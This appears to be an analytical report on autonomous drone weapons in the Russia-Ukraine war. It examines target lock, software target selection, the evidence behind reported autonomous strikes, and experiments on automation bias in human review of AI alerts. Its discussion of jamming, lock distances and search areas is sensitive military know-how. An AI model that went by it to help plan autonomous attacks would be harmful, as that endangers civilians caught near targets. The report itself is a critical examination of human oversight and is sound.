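Target lock is the first of five stages in The Fourth Law's plans. The second is a drone that drops a bomb by itself and then returns control to the pilot, who flies it home. The third is software that finds and identifies targets. With all three, the pilot would only launch the drone and mark a point on a map. The drone would do the rest in radio silence, so nobody could confirm the target or stop the attack. The last two stages are navigation without satellites and automatic take-off and landing.

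Russia has similar systems. According to the Institute for the Study of War, Russian developers announced in May 2025 that they had begun series production of the Tyuvik, a light attack drone that flies itself to a target after an operator has chosen it.

Fibre-optic drones offer an alternative to target lock where radio signals are jammed. The institute reports that both armies turned to them in 2024 and early 2025, when their work on machine vision ran into trouble. These drones trail a cable that carries the video and commands. A radio jammer cannot interrupt it, so the pilot can see and steer until impact. The cable restricts where the drone can fly, but its wide use weakens the claim that jamming forces an army to hand the final approach to software.

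### The claim of 70 to 80 per cent

The success rate rises from 10–20 per cent by hand to 70–80 per cent with an automated final approach. CSIS summarises this as three to four times more likely to succeed, but the ranges allow any factor from 3.5 (70 ÷ 20) to 8 (80 ÷ 10).

The gain from target lock also depends on the skill of the pilots it is compared with. Operators at the front told CSIS that missions with small, cheap FPV drones usually succeed 10 to 15 per cent of the time, while highly skilled pilots succeed 30 to 50 per cent of the time. The success rate with target lock would be 1.4 to 2.7 times that of the skilled pilots.

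CSIS does not give the number of flights or hits behind these interview figures, and it does not explain at what point in a mission the counting starts. The starting point could account for much of the difference, as a hypothetical example shows:

| | By hand | With target lock |
|---|---|---|
| Drones launched | 100 | 100 |
| Drones that get close enough to attack | 40 | 40 |
| Hits | 15 | 30 |
| Hits per launch | 15% | 30% |
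| Hits per drone that gets close enough | 38% | 75% |

In this example, target lock doubles the number of hits. But comparing the hit rate for all launches flown by hand (15 per cent) with the hit rate for all locks (75 per cent) would make the gain look fivefold.

Some evidence suggests that getting close enough to the target is a large part of the problem. The Institute for the Study of War reported that a Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested machine-vision drones for almost two years said in May 2025 that the technology was still "raw". The manufacturer said that crews struggled even to bring quadcopters within range of a target, that FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres, and that the drones had trouble following moving targets. The final approach normally worked on fixed-wing drones, according to the manufacturer.

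That is hard to reconcile with the CSIS figures, which give an average lock-on distance of 1 kilometre and a speed of 80 kilometres an hour for a moving target. The two may describe different products, or one may be the best result and the other the usual one.

CSIS also says that crews can now often use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. The average number of drones needed for one hit is 1 divided by the success rate, so a pilot who hits 12 per cent of the time needs about eight. The claims about drone numbers and success rates agree, but they may be the same estimate expressed in two ways.

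Even a small published count of locks and hits would help. If a unit reported 15 hits from 20 locks, the true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from 51 to 91 per cent. With 75 hits from 100 locks, the range would narrow to 65–83 per cent. The unit would also have to report the launches that never led to a lock and the kinds of target, since crews may save the system for large vehicles in the open.

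InternetUA's *ШІ змінює сучасну війну та прискорює роботу дронів* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report, gives a more recent Ukrainian figure, a tenfold rise in the number of strikes using AI in 2026. This does not show that the success rate rose, because crews may also have made ten times as many attempts. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs The Fourth Law, told NPR that AI "can make you 10,000 times more effective". He cannot have meant the hit rate, because a pilot who hits one time in ten can improve only tenfold.

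The lock probably brings some gain because it removes one cause of failure, the loss of the signal just before impact. The public evidence does not show how large the gain is.

### How long a pilot has to change their mind

A lock from farther away gives the pilot more time to reconsider. If the target is not moving, the time until impact is:

t = distance ÷ speed

A drone flying at 20 metres a second has 15 seconds before it reaches the target if it locks on at 300 metres, 50 seconds at 1 kilometre and 100 seconds at 2 kilometres. But the picture shows very little at those distances. The table assumes a camera with a 90-degree field of view, a picture 1,280 pixels wide and no optical zoom.

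| Distance | Time until impact | Truck, 8 m long | Person, 0.5 m wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 km | 100 s | about 3 pixels | less than 1 pixel |
| 1 km | 50 s | 5 pixels | less than 1 pixel |
| 300 m | 15 s | 17 pixels | 1 pixel |
| 100 m | 5 s | 51 pixels | 3 pixels |
| 50 m | 2.5 s | 102 pixels | 6 pixels |

For most of the time the pilot has, the truck is just a smudge. A child standing next to it becomes visible only in the last few seconds. A better lens or a second drone hovering nearby would improve the view, but enlarging part of the picture on the screen adds no detail.

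Signal delays also use up some of the time, because the pilot sees the scene late. Operators told CSIS about delays of two to three seconds. In the convoy simulation with three drones, people took a median of 7 to 11 seconds to make complex decisions after an interruption. If a pilot with a three-second delay took that long after a lock at 300 metres, the drone would have one to five seconds left to turn away.

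A truck's movement changes how long the drone takes to reach it after locking on. If the truck is driving away at 40 kilometres an hour, the gap closes at only about 9 metres a second, so a drone that locks on at 1 kilometre takes almost two minutes to reach it. That time falls to 32 seconds if the truck is driving towards the drone at the same speed.

If jamming has cut the link, the pilot can no longer intervene. CSIS describes portable Russian jammers that block signals within about 200 to 300 metres of valuable equipment. A drone flying at 20 metres a second spends its last 10 to 15 seconds within that range. After a lock at 1 kilometre, the pilot could still intervene for the first 35 to 40 seconds, but would lose the link before a person near the target was more than one or two pixels wide.

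### Does the drone only carry out the pilot's choice?

A common defence of target lock is that the machine makes no important decisions, because it only carries out a choice a person has already made. This defence relies on four premises: the person identified the object correctly, the drone is still following that object, nothing relevant has changed, and the person can still intervene.

If a pilot mistakes a farmer's truck for a military one and the drone hits it, the pilot, not the machine, still chose the target and made the mistake. But the pilot intended to attack a military truck, and the drone did not do that.

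The drone may also end up following the wrong object. Combat footage published in January 2024 shows a Russian Lancet-3 drone that locked on to an armoured vehicle, swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris, according to the Institute for the Study of War. If the operator chose the vehicle, the drone hit something that no one had chosen. As far as the footage shows, that mistake harmed no one, but a drone that switched from a truck to a minibus overtaking it would be following a target that neither the pilot nor anyone else had chosen.

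The longer a drone's approach takes, the harder it is to rule out changes on the ground. Defenders of target lock can compare it to artillery. A shell may fly for half a minute and nobody can call it back, yet people still say that the gunners chose the target. The comparison is fair for a truck parked in an empty field, and the drone is probably more accurate than the shell.

The comparison with an artillery shell works less well for a moving truck, because a locked drone follows the truck, while a shell flies to a place the gunners can look at before they fire. If the pilot locks on from a kilometre behind and the truck drives away at 40 kilometres an hour, it covers another 1,250 metres before the drone reaches it. By then the driver, who may not know about the drone, may have driven into the middle of a village, and the drone will explode there.

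The pilot could make up for much of this by breaking off the attack when the truck reached the first houses. But armies want target lock largely because it works after jamming has cut the link, when the pilot can no longer intervene. A pilot has much better reason to rely on the defence when a clearly identified vehicle is standing alone a few seconds away than when a distant truck is driving towards a village behind a jammer.

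### What the drone does when the link fails

People choose beforehand what a drone will do if it loses its link. VGI-9 has a cruise mode that the operator can switch on during disruption. The drone then keeps its height, speed and direction until it has passed through the jamming, and the pilot can resume the search on the other side. It does not choose a target in this mode. A drone that has already locked on to a target can finish its approach.

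Designers could also have the drone start looking for a target by itself once the link fails. CSIS and the Institute for the Study of War describe systems that hold their course or home in on a target after losing contact, but neither describes a drone that starts a search because it has lost contact. The idea still matters because a small change to the software would greatly change the attack.

Such a drone would switch from a human's choice of target to its own when it lost its signal, often because of enemy jamming. Hills and friendly jamming can also cut the signal. CSIS reports that Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, then the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, said friendly jamming frequently interferes with Ukrainian drones. A pilot might lose contact over a village, or over Ukrainian trenches, and have no way of knowing what the drone was now searching for.

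A cautious rule would let the drone finish attacking a target it had already locked on to, but not find a new one. Even then, it might hit the moving truck when the pilot had been about to break off. A stricter rule would make the drone abandon the attack whenever the link failed, but then the enemy could defeat it with any jammer, and the army would have little reason to buy it.

### When software picks the target

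A drone needs machine selection only if nobody can pick its target in advance, as with a truck that may move before the drone arrives. Distance alone does not require it, because a fixed target such as a refinery will still be there after a long flight. The Lyutyi, a long-range Ukrainian drone, reportedly accounts for up to 80 per cent of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries. One of its operators told CSIS that each mission comes with a plan of 15 to 20 pages describing the target and the flight minute by minute. Analysts pick the refinery, a computer flies parts of the route, and a person mostly steers the final approach.

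For targets that move, people can instead give the drone an area and a list of target classes. The table compares this method with target lock and with the hypothetical drone that searches after losing its link.

| | Target lock | Search of a set area | Search after the link fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the object | The pilot | Software, from the permitted classes | The pilot, then software |
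| Who confirms it | The pilot | Nobody, unless the drone has to ask | Nobody, once the link has failed |
| Who steers | The drone | The drone | The pilot, then the drone |
| Who can stop it | The pilot, while the link works | Someone with a working link, if the drone has one | Nobody, once the link has failed |
| What people know beforehand | Which object the drone will attack | The area and the kinds of object | The kinds of object, but not when or where the search will start |

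A search also creates more opportunities for mistakes than a lock. Suppose there are no military vehicles in the area and 50 farm trucks. The software correctly rejects each farm truck 98 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent. If the drone inspects all 50, the chance that it attacks one of them is:

1 − 0.98^50 = 0.64, or 64 per cent

Like a pilot who finds no military vehicle, the drone can fly home without attacking, but only if its software rejects all 50 trucks. The more trucks there are, the less likely this is, so people who draw a larger search area accept a higher risk of a mistaken attack even if the software stays the same.

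ZIR, the Ukrainian recognition system with separate classes for civilian and military vehicles, is hard to classify as either target lock or machine selection. According to CSIS, it detects targets automatically, locks on from 1 kilometre away and can operate by itself for up to 3 kilometres. This is target lock with a suggestion from the software if the pilot approves the object before the drone attacks, and machine selection if the drone attacks whatever it has detected. CSIS does not make clear which happens in combat.

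The company aims to build a system that flies, finds and attacks by itself. CSIS writes that ZIR can already operate without communication on missions to find and destroy targets within a specified zone, but it presents this as a step towards that goal and gives no example from combat. ZIR's developers trained it on publicly available data, so it may have learned to classify targets as civilian or military from pictures that differ from what the drone films at the front.

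### Interceptors

Letting a machine choose the target is easier to justify when the target is another drone. Zavadska (2026) reported in *Ukraine Scales Up Autonomous Drones That Intercept Shaheds* that Ukraine was scaling up interceptors against Russian Shahed attack drones in June 2026. The system automates 95 per cent of the interception and has succeeded against Shaheds in combat tests.

The percentage does not show who makes the decision to attack, and the remaining 5 per cent could be the most important part. In a five-minute interception, that is 15 seconds, which is long enough for a person to look at the target and approve the attack. It could equally be the work of carrying the interceptor to its launch point.

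A Shahed has no crew, and if three of them are approaching a city, it hardly matters which one the interceptor picks. There are also far fewer objects in the sky that look like a Shahed than trucks on a road that look like a military truck. The serious mistakes would be attacking an aircraft with people in it or letting debris fall on a crowded street.

At low altitude, enemy drones look more like friendly ones. The Fourth Law has proposed sentry drones that would stand in front of a trench, watch the sky with cameras and take off by themselves to ram an approaching FPV drone. An attacker 300 metres away, flying at 20 metres a second, would arrive in 15 seconds, and waiting for a soldier to approve the launch could use up much of that time. But Ukrainian FPV drones fly over the same trenches, and a sentry drone could destroy one by mistake.

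### Reports of drones that picked their own targets

There are several claims about which attack was the first by a drone that chose its own target, and the best known concerns Libya. In March 2021, a United Nations panel of experts reported that Libyan government forces had pursued retreating opponents in 2020 with drones and autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, a small quadcopter made by the Turkish company STM. The panel wrote that these weapons had been programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator.

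The panel did not show that any particular Kargu-2 had selected its own target, or that one had killed someone in such an attack. A drone without a data connection could have been pursuing a target that an operator had already locked on to. STM's chief executive later denied that the drone could select and attack a target without an operator. The case is evidence that the weapon was in Libya, but only weak evidence that it selected targets there by itself.

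On 18 May 2025, a Ukrainian electronic warfare expert observed six Russian drones flying together, with wings of different colours that apparently helped them recognise one another. They fit the description of the model Ukrainian military intelligence calls the V2U. According to the Institute for the Study of War, the V2U reportedly navigates visually by the terrain, detects, classifies and selects targets, and needs no operator to authorise the strike. Russian forces were reportedly launching 30 to 50 a day in test groups of two to six.

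At that rate Russia would have launched between 900 and 1,500 in a month, which is a lot for a test. The number of launches does not show how often the software found a target, how often it chose the right one, or whether some drones flew to fixed coordinates instead.

The claim about Ukrainian drones comes from a single manufacturer, Aero Center. Its head, Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, described a one-off test in which quadcopters flew to the front line and switched to a "Terminator" mode that was supposed to find and attack any target in a set area. Piloted drones later found a "couple" of dead Russian soldiers there, according to InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування* (2026), which summarises reports in New Scientist and Ars Technica.

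Finding bodies afterwards does not show what killed them, especially at a front where soldiers die from artillery and piloted drones every day. Video from the quadcopters would be better evidence. InternetUA adds that it is unclear how well the drones chose targets compared with human pilots. A Ukrainian commander said pilots in that unit use only semi-autonomous systems, with people making the key decisions.

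### The evidence from Zaporizhzhia

There is more physical evidence about the Russian drone that hit a wall near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 and killed three civilians. Ukrainian officials and forensic experts told The New York Times what they had found and why they believed that software chose the final target (Kramer, 2026, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*). Meduza, a Russian news outlet, added in its summary of the findings that the drone had flown in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals.

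Most of the evidence rules out a pilot, but it is weaker evidence that the drone selected its own target. A simpler explanation is that the drone could have used its camera to navigate to fixed coordinates.

| What investigators reported | A pilot with a radio link | Flight to fixed coordinates | Machine selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| No antenna and no radio signals | Does not fit | Fits | Fits |
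| A camera and a small computer | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Stored images of the terrain | Unnecessary | Fits | Fits |
| Code showing which objects the drone was to recognise and attack | Possible | Unnecessary | Fits |

The code is therefore the most important evidence. The computer's memory was not encrypted, and officials said the code showed what types of object the developers had trained the drone to attack, such as propane tanks. This shows what the software could do, but not whether it had recognised a propane tank before the drone hit the wall.

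All of this evidence comes from one side in the war. The Times photographed the computers inside two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed from the photographs which model they were. According to Meduza, the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. It would be worth releasing the code, at least to independent experts, so they could check whether it contains a rule for attacking what the software recognises or only a rule for navigation.

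Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the attack the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) made a broader claim, that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia has inflicted without a human in the loop. Bondar's wording is safer because, if the reports about the V2U are correct, Russian drones had been picking targets for more than a year and may have killed soldiers without anyone documenting it.

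Kramer reports that some experts favour AI in future weapons because they think a weapon that can see its target is safer than a bomb or shell that just falls. That may be true if the people who set the targets are trying to spare civilians. But local air defence officials said Russia was aiming its test drones in Zaporizhzhia at petrol station pumps and propane tanks, and at military recruitment centres. Better recognition of propane tanks would have made an attack on a petrol station more likely to succeed.

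### From 2025 to the autumn of 2026

In 2025 CSIS concluded that autonomy was "not yet present on the battlefield" in Ukraine, mainly because the technology was not good enough. In June of that year, a review by the Institute for the Study of War found that neither army was using AI drones at scale, but it also reported that some Russian drones selected their own targets. This differs from CSIS's conclusion, although the review is often cited in support of it.

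The institute also mentioned a Ukrainian carrier drone. According to the minister Mykhailo Fedorov, it could deliver two FPV drones up to 300 kilometres away and find and strike targets by itself, but the institute considered it unclear how autonomous the system really was.

By the autumn of 2026, the CSIS conclusion was out of date. Ukrainian officials said Russia had been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. Fedorov, by then a former defence minister, said Ukraine was testing systems in Russian-occupied Crimea that select targets independently. Meduza wrote in August that nobody had reported deaths from the Crimean tests. Fedorov's statement is better evidence that Ukraine has machine selection than Kokhanovskyi's account, because Fedorov was the minister responsible for the programme.

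The institute's conclusion is still correct for machine selection but not for target lock. Meduza wrote that armies already use machine vision on a large scale for the last stage of an attack, after an operator has chosen the target. Public reports describe machine selection only in tests and do not give the number of drones that have it.

Other accounts from the autumn are easy to misread. Radio Svoboda's October report had a headline that translates as "Found it, hit it. Now without an operator". This could describe a drone that selects its own target, or one whose software points out a target and finishes the attack after the pilot approves it. The Financial Times report that InternetUA summarised in September describes drones that recognise dozens of categories of military objects, with an operator who sets the parameters before launch. Whether these drones select their own targets depends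 on whether the operator also approves the object the drone finds, but the summary mentions only that people still set the rules in a number of systems.

UNN's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026) concluded in September that the technology could not yet fully replace the operator. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, warned that month about the dangers of autonomous drones with AI, according to 24 Kanal's *Автономність без контролю* (2026), which still called the human role decisive. In October, NPR reported President Volodymyr Zelenskyy's warning that AI could take over battlefield decisions as early as 2027. Since he described this as a future danger, software was probably not yet choosing most of the targets.

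## Whether operators catch the machine's errors

Ukrainian and American officials insist that people make the final decision on strikes. When software labels a farmer's truck a "military vehicle", this protects the farmer only if the person deciding notices the error. Experiments on how often people notice such errors have produced very different results.

### Following wrong advice, rejecting right advice

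Automation bias means following a machine's advice when it is wrong (an error of commission) or missing something because the machine did not flag it (an error of omission). An officer makes an error of commission by approving a false "military vehicle" label without looking at the hay on the trailer, and an error of omission by overlooking a rocket launcher in plain view because no box appeared around it. Algorithm aversion means rejecting the machine's advice when it is right. After nine false alarms about tractors, the officer may dismiss a tenth alert that correctly identifies a rocket launcher.

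Air defence crews have both accepted wrong classifications from their systems and rejected correct ones. During the Iraq war in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries hit a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. According to *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026), the crews accepted the system's classification although they had noticed that some of its displays were wrong. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

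Telling officers to trust the software less does not solve the problem. In the earlier country road example, the software produced about 135 alerts, 35 of them right and 100 wrong. The table shows what four officers would do with them.

| How the officer decides | Wrong alerts accepted | Right alerts rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100 | 0 |
| Accepts half, at random | 50 | 17 or 18 |
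| Rejects everything | 0 | 35 |
| Checks the video and judges 90 per cent of alerts correctly | 10 | 3 or 4 |

An officer who becomes more sceptical of every alert accepts fewer false ones but rejects more correct ones. Both errors fall only if the officer gets better at telling correct alerts from false ones. An officer might also learn to recognise the software's typical mistakes, and so accept fewer of them, but still reject correct alerts as often as before.

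More accurate software can make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. A reviewer who finds a mistake in every third alert keeps looking for mistakes, but a reviewer who has seen 200 correct alerts in a row will find it hard to check the next one as carefully.

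### The West Point experiment

Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022. The civilians were no older than 25 and had attended university.

Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each one belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. They could tell by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, everyone did ten more rounds with 10 or 7 seconds to identify each aircraft. They gave their own answer first. An adviser then recommended "friendly" or "enemy", and they could keep their answer or change it.

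The experiment randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it was described as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether its advice was right. Some rounds had no advice. The main comparison covers only the AI's advice in the five easier rounds, because in the harder rounds a feature was completely hidden, so nobody could check the advice against the picture.

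| | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
| Changed to the AI's wrong answer | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Did not change to the AI's right answer | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). Both groups rejected correct advice about equally often. Whatever protected the cadets from automation bias therefore seems not to have reduced their algorithm aversion.

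### What the percentages are percentages of

The 3.9 per cent figure understates how often the cadets followed wrong advice when they received it, because the 516 rounds appear to include every easier round with AI advice, even those where the advice was right. If half of the advice was wrong, the cadets followed wrong advice in 20 of about 258 rounds, or 7.8 per cent. On the same assumption, the civilians did so in 143 of about 796, or 18.0 per cent.

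Kahn and colleagues also ran a regression, which estimates the difference between the groups while adjusting for age, sex, practice score, trust in AI and background in AI. Using only the 870 rounds in which the AI's advice was wrong, they estimated that cadets followed it 8.3 per cent of the time (plausible range 4.4 to 12.1) and civilians 18.2 per cent (15.0 to 21.3). These figures are about twice the first ones because they divide by about half as many rounds, and they better measure how often people follow an AI that is wrong.

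The 45 per cent figure for rejecting right advice has a more serious problem, because it appears to count participants who were already right and kept their answer when the AI agreed with them. Cadets were right in 77 per cent of practice rounds and civilians in 52 per cent, hardly better than guessing. If both groups were as accurate in their first answers in the easier rounds, right advice contradicted the cadets only about 59 times, and they ignored it in about half of those cases, compared with about 80 per cent for the civilians. These rough estimates suggest that the cadets may have been less prone to algorithm aversion too. Kahn and colleagues warn that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

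The researchers think training made the difference. West Point teaches all its cadets about AI and military decisions, and the cadets knew more about AI than the civilians did. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people, while more civilians agreed than disagreed. But in the regression, only being a cadet predicted who followed wrong advice; background in AI and trust in it did not. Cadets differ from civilians in many ways besides training, possibly including how seriously they take a test on enemy aircraft.

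The comparison has other limits. Chatbots became popular in the three years between the two surveys. Of the 529 cadets invited, 45 per cent completed the survey for a tiny course bonus, and volunteers may be more careful than the rest. They all spent about 12 minutes at a screen, and their mistakes harmed nobody. The experiment also could not test for missed alerts, because participants could not revise their answers in the rounds without advice.

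Omission errors matter a great deal for drone video because an officer who reviews only alerts will never see the vehicles the software misses. On the country road, it missed 15 of the 50 military vehicles. Some evidence comes from an experiment, described by Jovchevski and colleagues, in which 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs in a simulator. In simple cases, incorrect advice from the software raised errors of omission by 33 per cent and errors of commission by 66 per cent, compared with working without the software.

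### A little knowledge of AI

The civilians came from a larger survey that Horowitz and Kahn reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; published in a journal in 2024). In that survey, 9,000 adults did the same aircraft task, 1,000 from each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia.

Horowitz and Kahn expected people with a little knowledge of AI to rely on it the most, because they would know enough to feel confident but too little to recognise its limits. The researchers combined knowledge, familiarity and experience into one index. People at the bottom of the index changed their answers after AI advice 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with some background in AI and 16 per cent for those at the top.

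This fits their expectation, but changing an answer was not necessarily an error, since the advice was often right. The share of changes that were improvements is more informative. Among people who had done badly in practice, only about half of the changes made by those who knew little about AI were improvements, which is what blind switching would produce. For those with the most background in AI, the share was almost 70 per cent. Few people were near the top of the index, and only 25 of about 9,000 answered both quiz questions on AI correctly, so the figures for experts are less certain than the size of the survey suggests.

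Participants who were better at the task itself also changed their answers less often after AI advice. Those who got every practice round right did so 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got none right. For a drone unit, this suggests teaching reviewers to recognise vehicles as well as teaching them about AI.

### False cues in virtual reality

*Human-AI Teaming Under Deception* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2025) used a task closer to watching drone video. The 17 participants, whose average age was 24, wore virtual-reality headsets and saw a landscape from a quadcopter 25 metres up, which they did not steer. When objects appeared on the ground, participants pressed a button for "target" or "non-target". Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory funded the research.

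A ring appeared around each object as it came into view, red if the AI classified the object as a target and blue if it did not. Participants knew the AI was imperfect and that they should make their own judgement, but they had only 2.5 seconds to answer. In half of the blocks, the researchers simulated night by cutting the light by 50 per cent and lowering the sun. The results below come from these blocks.

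Baker and colleagues then used a computer to combine the individual answers into all 24,310 possible teams of eight, whose members never met, and took each team's majority vote as its decision.

| Dark blocks | Majority of eight |
|---|---|
| All cues | 89.4% right |
| Right cues | 99.0% right |
| Wrong cues | 42.6% right |

When the cue was wrong, the average participant was right 43.5 per cent of the time. Random guessing would have given 50 per cent, so the cue must have led people towards the wrong answer.

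With 2.5 seconds and a dim picture, following the cue was a reasonable way to get a good score. The three results in the table imply that the cue was wrong in about one trial in six, so someone who always followed it would have been right about 83 per cent of the time. The average participant in the dark blocks was right 84 per cent of the time. But in drone operations the average can hide the cases that matter most, because the wrong cues may all come from the same decoy or the same type of farm vehicle.

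The large number of teams also makes the result look more certain than it is. All 24,310 teams are drawn from the same 17 people, and the cues were wrong in only one trial in six, or about 25 scenes in the dark blocks.

### Why eight people were no better than one

A majority vote is more accurate than the individual voters if each is right more than half the time and their errors are independent. If eight people are each right 70 per cent of the time, a majority vote with ties decided by a coin toss is right 87 per cent of the time. One person may miss a gun mount on a truck and another may mistake a shadow for one, but five of the eight will seldom be wrong about the same truck.

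A shared cue undermines both conditions. It can push each person's accuracy below 50 per cent, and a vote is then less accurate than a single person. If eight people judged independently and were each right 43.5 per cent of the time, their vote would be right only 36 per cent of the time. The cue also makes people wrong about the same objects. In the extreme case, all eight follow the ring, and the vote gives the same answer as the machine.

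An army that requires three officers to approve a target may get much less protection than it expects if all three see the same red box first. One of them could instead look at the video without the box, or at images from another sensor.

When Baker and colleagues gave more weight to confident answers, the teams' accuracy with wrong cues rose only from 42.6 to 54.4 per cent. Even participants who reported very high confidence were right only about 58 per cent of the time.

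The researchers also recorded electrical activity from the scalp with 32 electrodes. For each participant, they trained a program to predict from these signals whether that person's decision would be right, and they used the programs' outputs in the vote instead of the participants' button presses. This raised the teams' accuracy to 68.3 per cent when the cues were wrong. The most useful signals came about 0.27 seconds after the ring appeared, mostly from the back of the head, where the brain processes images. These signals differed between targets and non-targets even when people went on to press the wrong button. Baker and colleagues conclude that these people had registered the object correctly and that the cue influenced a later stage of the decision.

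This is evidence about automation bias, but it is far from a practical remedy. The researchers calculated the team results afterwards, so nobody received a warning during the task. They also appear to have tested each program on all of a participant's usable trials, including some used to train it, which would make the 68.3 per cent figure too high. The best individual in each team was right 82.6 per cent of the time when the cues were wrong, so finding that person would have helped more than reading everyone's brain signals.

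### Why the two experiments differ

Cadets followed wrong advice about 8 per cent of the time, while the participants in virtual reality gave wrong answers after more than half of the wrong cues. These rates are not directly comparable, because the first counts only cadets who changed a right answer to a wrong one, while the second includes participants who would have been wrong in the dark even without a cue. Their number is unknown because every trial had a cue.

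A fairer comparison is how much more accurate people were with right advice than with wrong advice. In the aircraft task, this difference is the share of people who changed to a right answer plus the share who changed to a wrong one. If half of the advice was right, the difference was about 19 percentage points for the cadets and 28 for the civilians. In virtual reality, the results above imply that the average participant was right about 93 per cent of the time with right cues and 43.5 per cent with wrong ones, a difference of about 49 points. The advice had a large effect in both experiments, but a larger one in virtual reality.

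| | Aircraft survey | Virtual reality |
|---|---|---|
| When the advice appeared | After the person's own answer | Together with the object |
| Time to identify the object | 10 or 7 seconds | 2.5 seconds |
| Picture | Features visible enough to check, in the rounds analysed | Half the normal light |
| How often the advice was right | About half of the time | About five times in six |
| Form of the advice | A written recommendation | The colour of the ring around the object |

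Military training can explain only part of this, because the civilians in the survey had none and still relied on the advice less than the participants in virtual reality did. The difference in reliability probably also contributed, since the aircraft adviser was no more accurate than chance, while the ring was usually worth following.

Timing probably matters too. Participants in the aircraft survey had already committed to an answer and needed a reason to change it, whereas those in virtual reality saw the machine's answer before they could form their own. *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (2026) examines this possibility by using the same drone task to compare an instant cue, right 78 per cent of the time, with a delayed one.

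Two medical experiments support the same conclusion. In the first, described by Jovchevski and colleagues, 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, on their own and with an AI's suggestion. In 560 estimates with AI help, they replaced their own assessment with the AI's 67 times. This improved the result 29 times and made it worse 38 times, so wrong advice overturned a better judgement in about 7 per cent of the 560 estimates.

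The second experiment found a far larger effect. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with a suggested category they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions had all been right, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the rest.

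The type of advice may also matter. Jovchevski and colleagues cite research showing that automation bias tends to increase when software recommends a specific action instead of supporting a person's analysis. In an old flight simulator experiment, 75 per cent of pilots shut down an engine that was not on fire when an automated checklist recommended it. With a traditional checklist, 25 per cent made the same mistake. By the same logic, an officer may find it harder to disagree with "strike this truck" than with "possible truck".

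### How long 135 alerts take

However careful a reviewer is, checking takes time. If an officer spends 30 seconds on each of the 135 alerts from the country road, the total is:

135 × 30 seconds = 4,050 seconds, or about 67 minutes

| Time per alert | Total for 135 alerts | What the officer can do |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 11 minutes | Glance at the box and read the label |
| 30 seconds | 67 minutes | Watch a short clip and look at earlier sightings on the map |
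| 2 minutes | 4.5 hours | Ask the drone crew for a view from another side |

If the alerts arrive over a whole day, one officer can easily give each of them 30 seconds. If 135 arrive every hour, an officer working at that pace without a break falls more than seven minutes behind each hour and has about 120 alerts waiting at the end of an eight-hour shift. In practice the officer will speed up. Someone who also answers the radio and has only 20 minutes an hour for alerts can spend about nine seconds on each.

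Near the assembly area in the earlier example, the software produced 1,480 alerts, of which 80 were wrong. Reviewing each one for 30 seconds would take more than 12 hours, and the officer would find a mistake about every nine minutes. The review is harder work than on the country road, although the software is much more precise here.

### Real review and formal approval

An operator's review of an alert is meaningful only if the operator could discover that the alert is wrong and reject it. That requires evidence other than the label, enough time to examine it, the skill to understand it and the authority to say no. If any of these is missing, the approval is only a formality. For example, an officer who sees a map symbol and no video cannot discover that the "truck" is a tractor, even with an hour to think.

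Jovchevski and colleagues argue that mistakes people make when they have no time to check the machine's advice should not count as automation bias. In their view, a person is biased only if usable evidence against the advice was available and the person either did not look at it or looked and followed the machine anyway. If an army gives its analysts a few seconds per target, the fault lies in how the army uses the system. The distinction matters in practice because an investigator who blames bias will recommend training, which cannot give the analysts more time.

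Their example is Lavender, a program the Israeli military used in Gaza to list suspected combatants. They cite reports that analysts sometimes approved names after only a few seconds each. Kahn and colleagues consider those reports probably wrong and write that the errors reflected the level of confidence commanders had agreed to accept. The two accounts place the failure at different levels, but a more alert analyst would not have solved the problem in either.

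An organisation can also discourage review without intending to. If rejecting an alert requires a written explanation and approving it takes one click, a tired officer has a reason to approve. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey in which Canadian judges and lawyers preferred to use risk-assessment software because it reduced the personal and professional risk of their decisions, even though many of them did not find it particularly reliable. An officer who approves a wrong target on the software's advice can likewise point to that advice, but has no such defence for rejecting a correct target.

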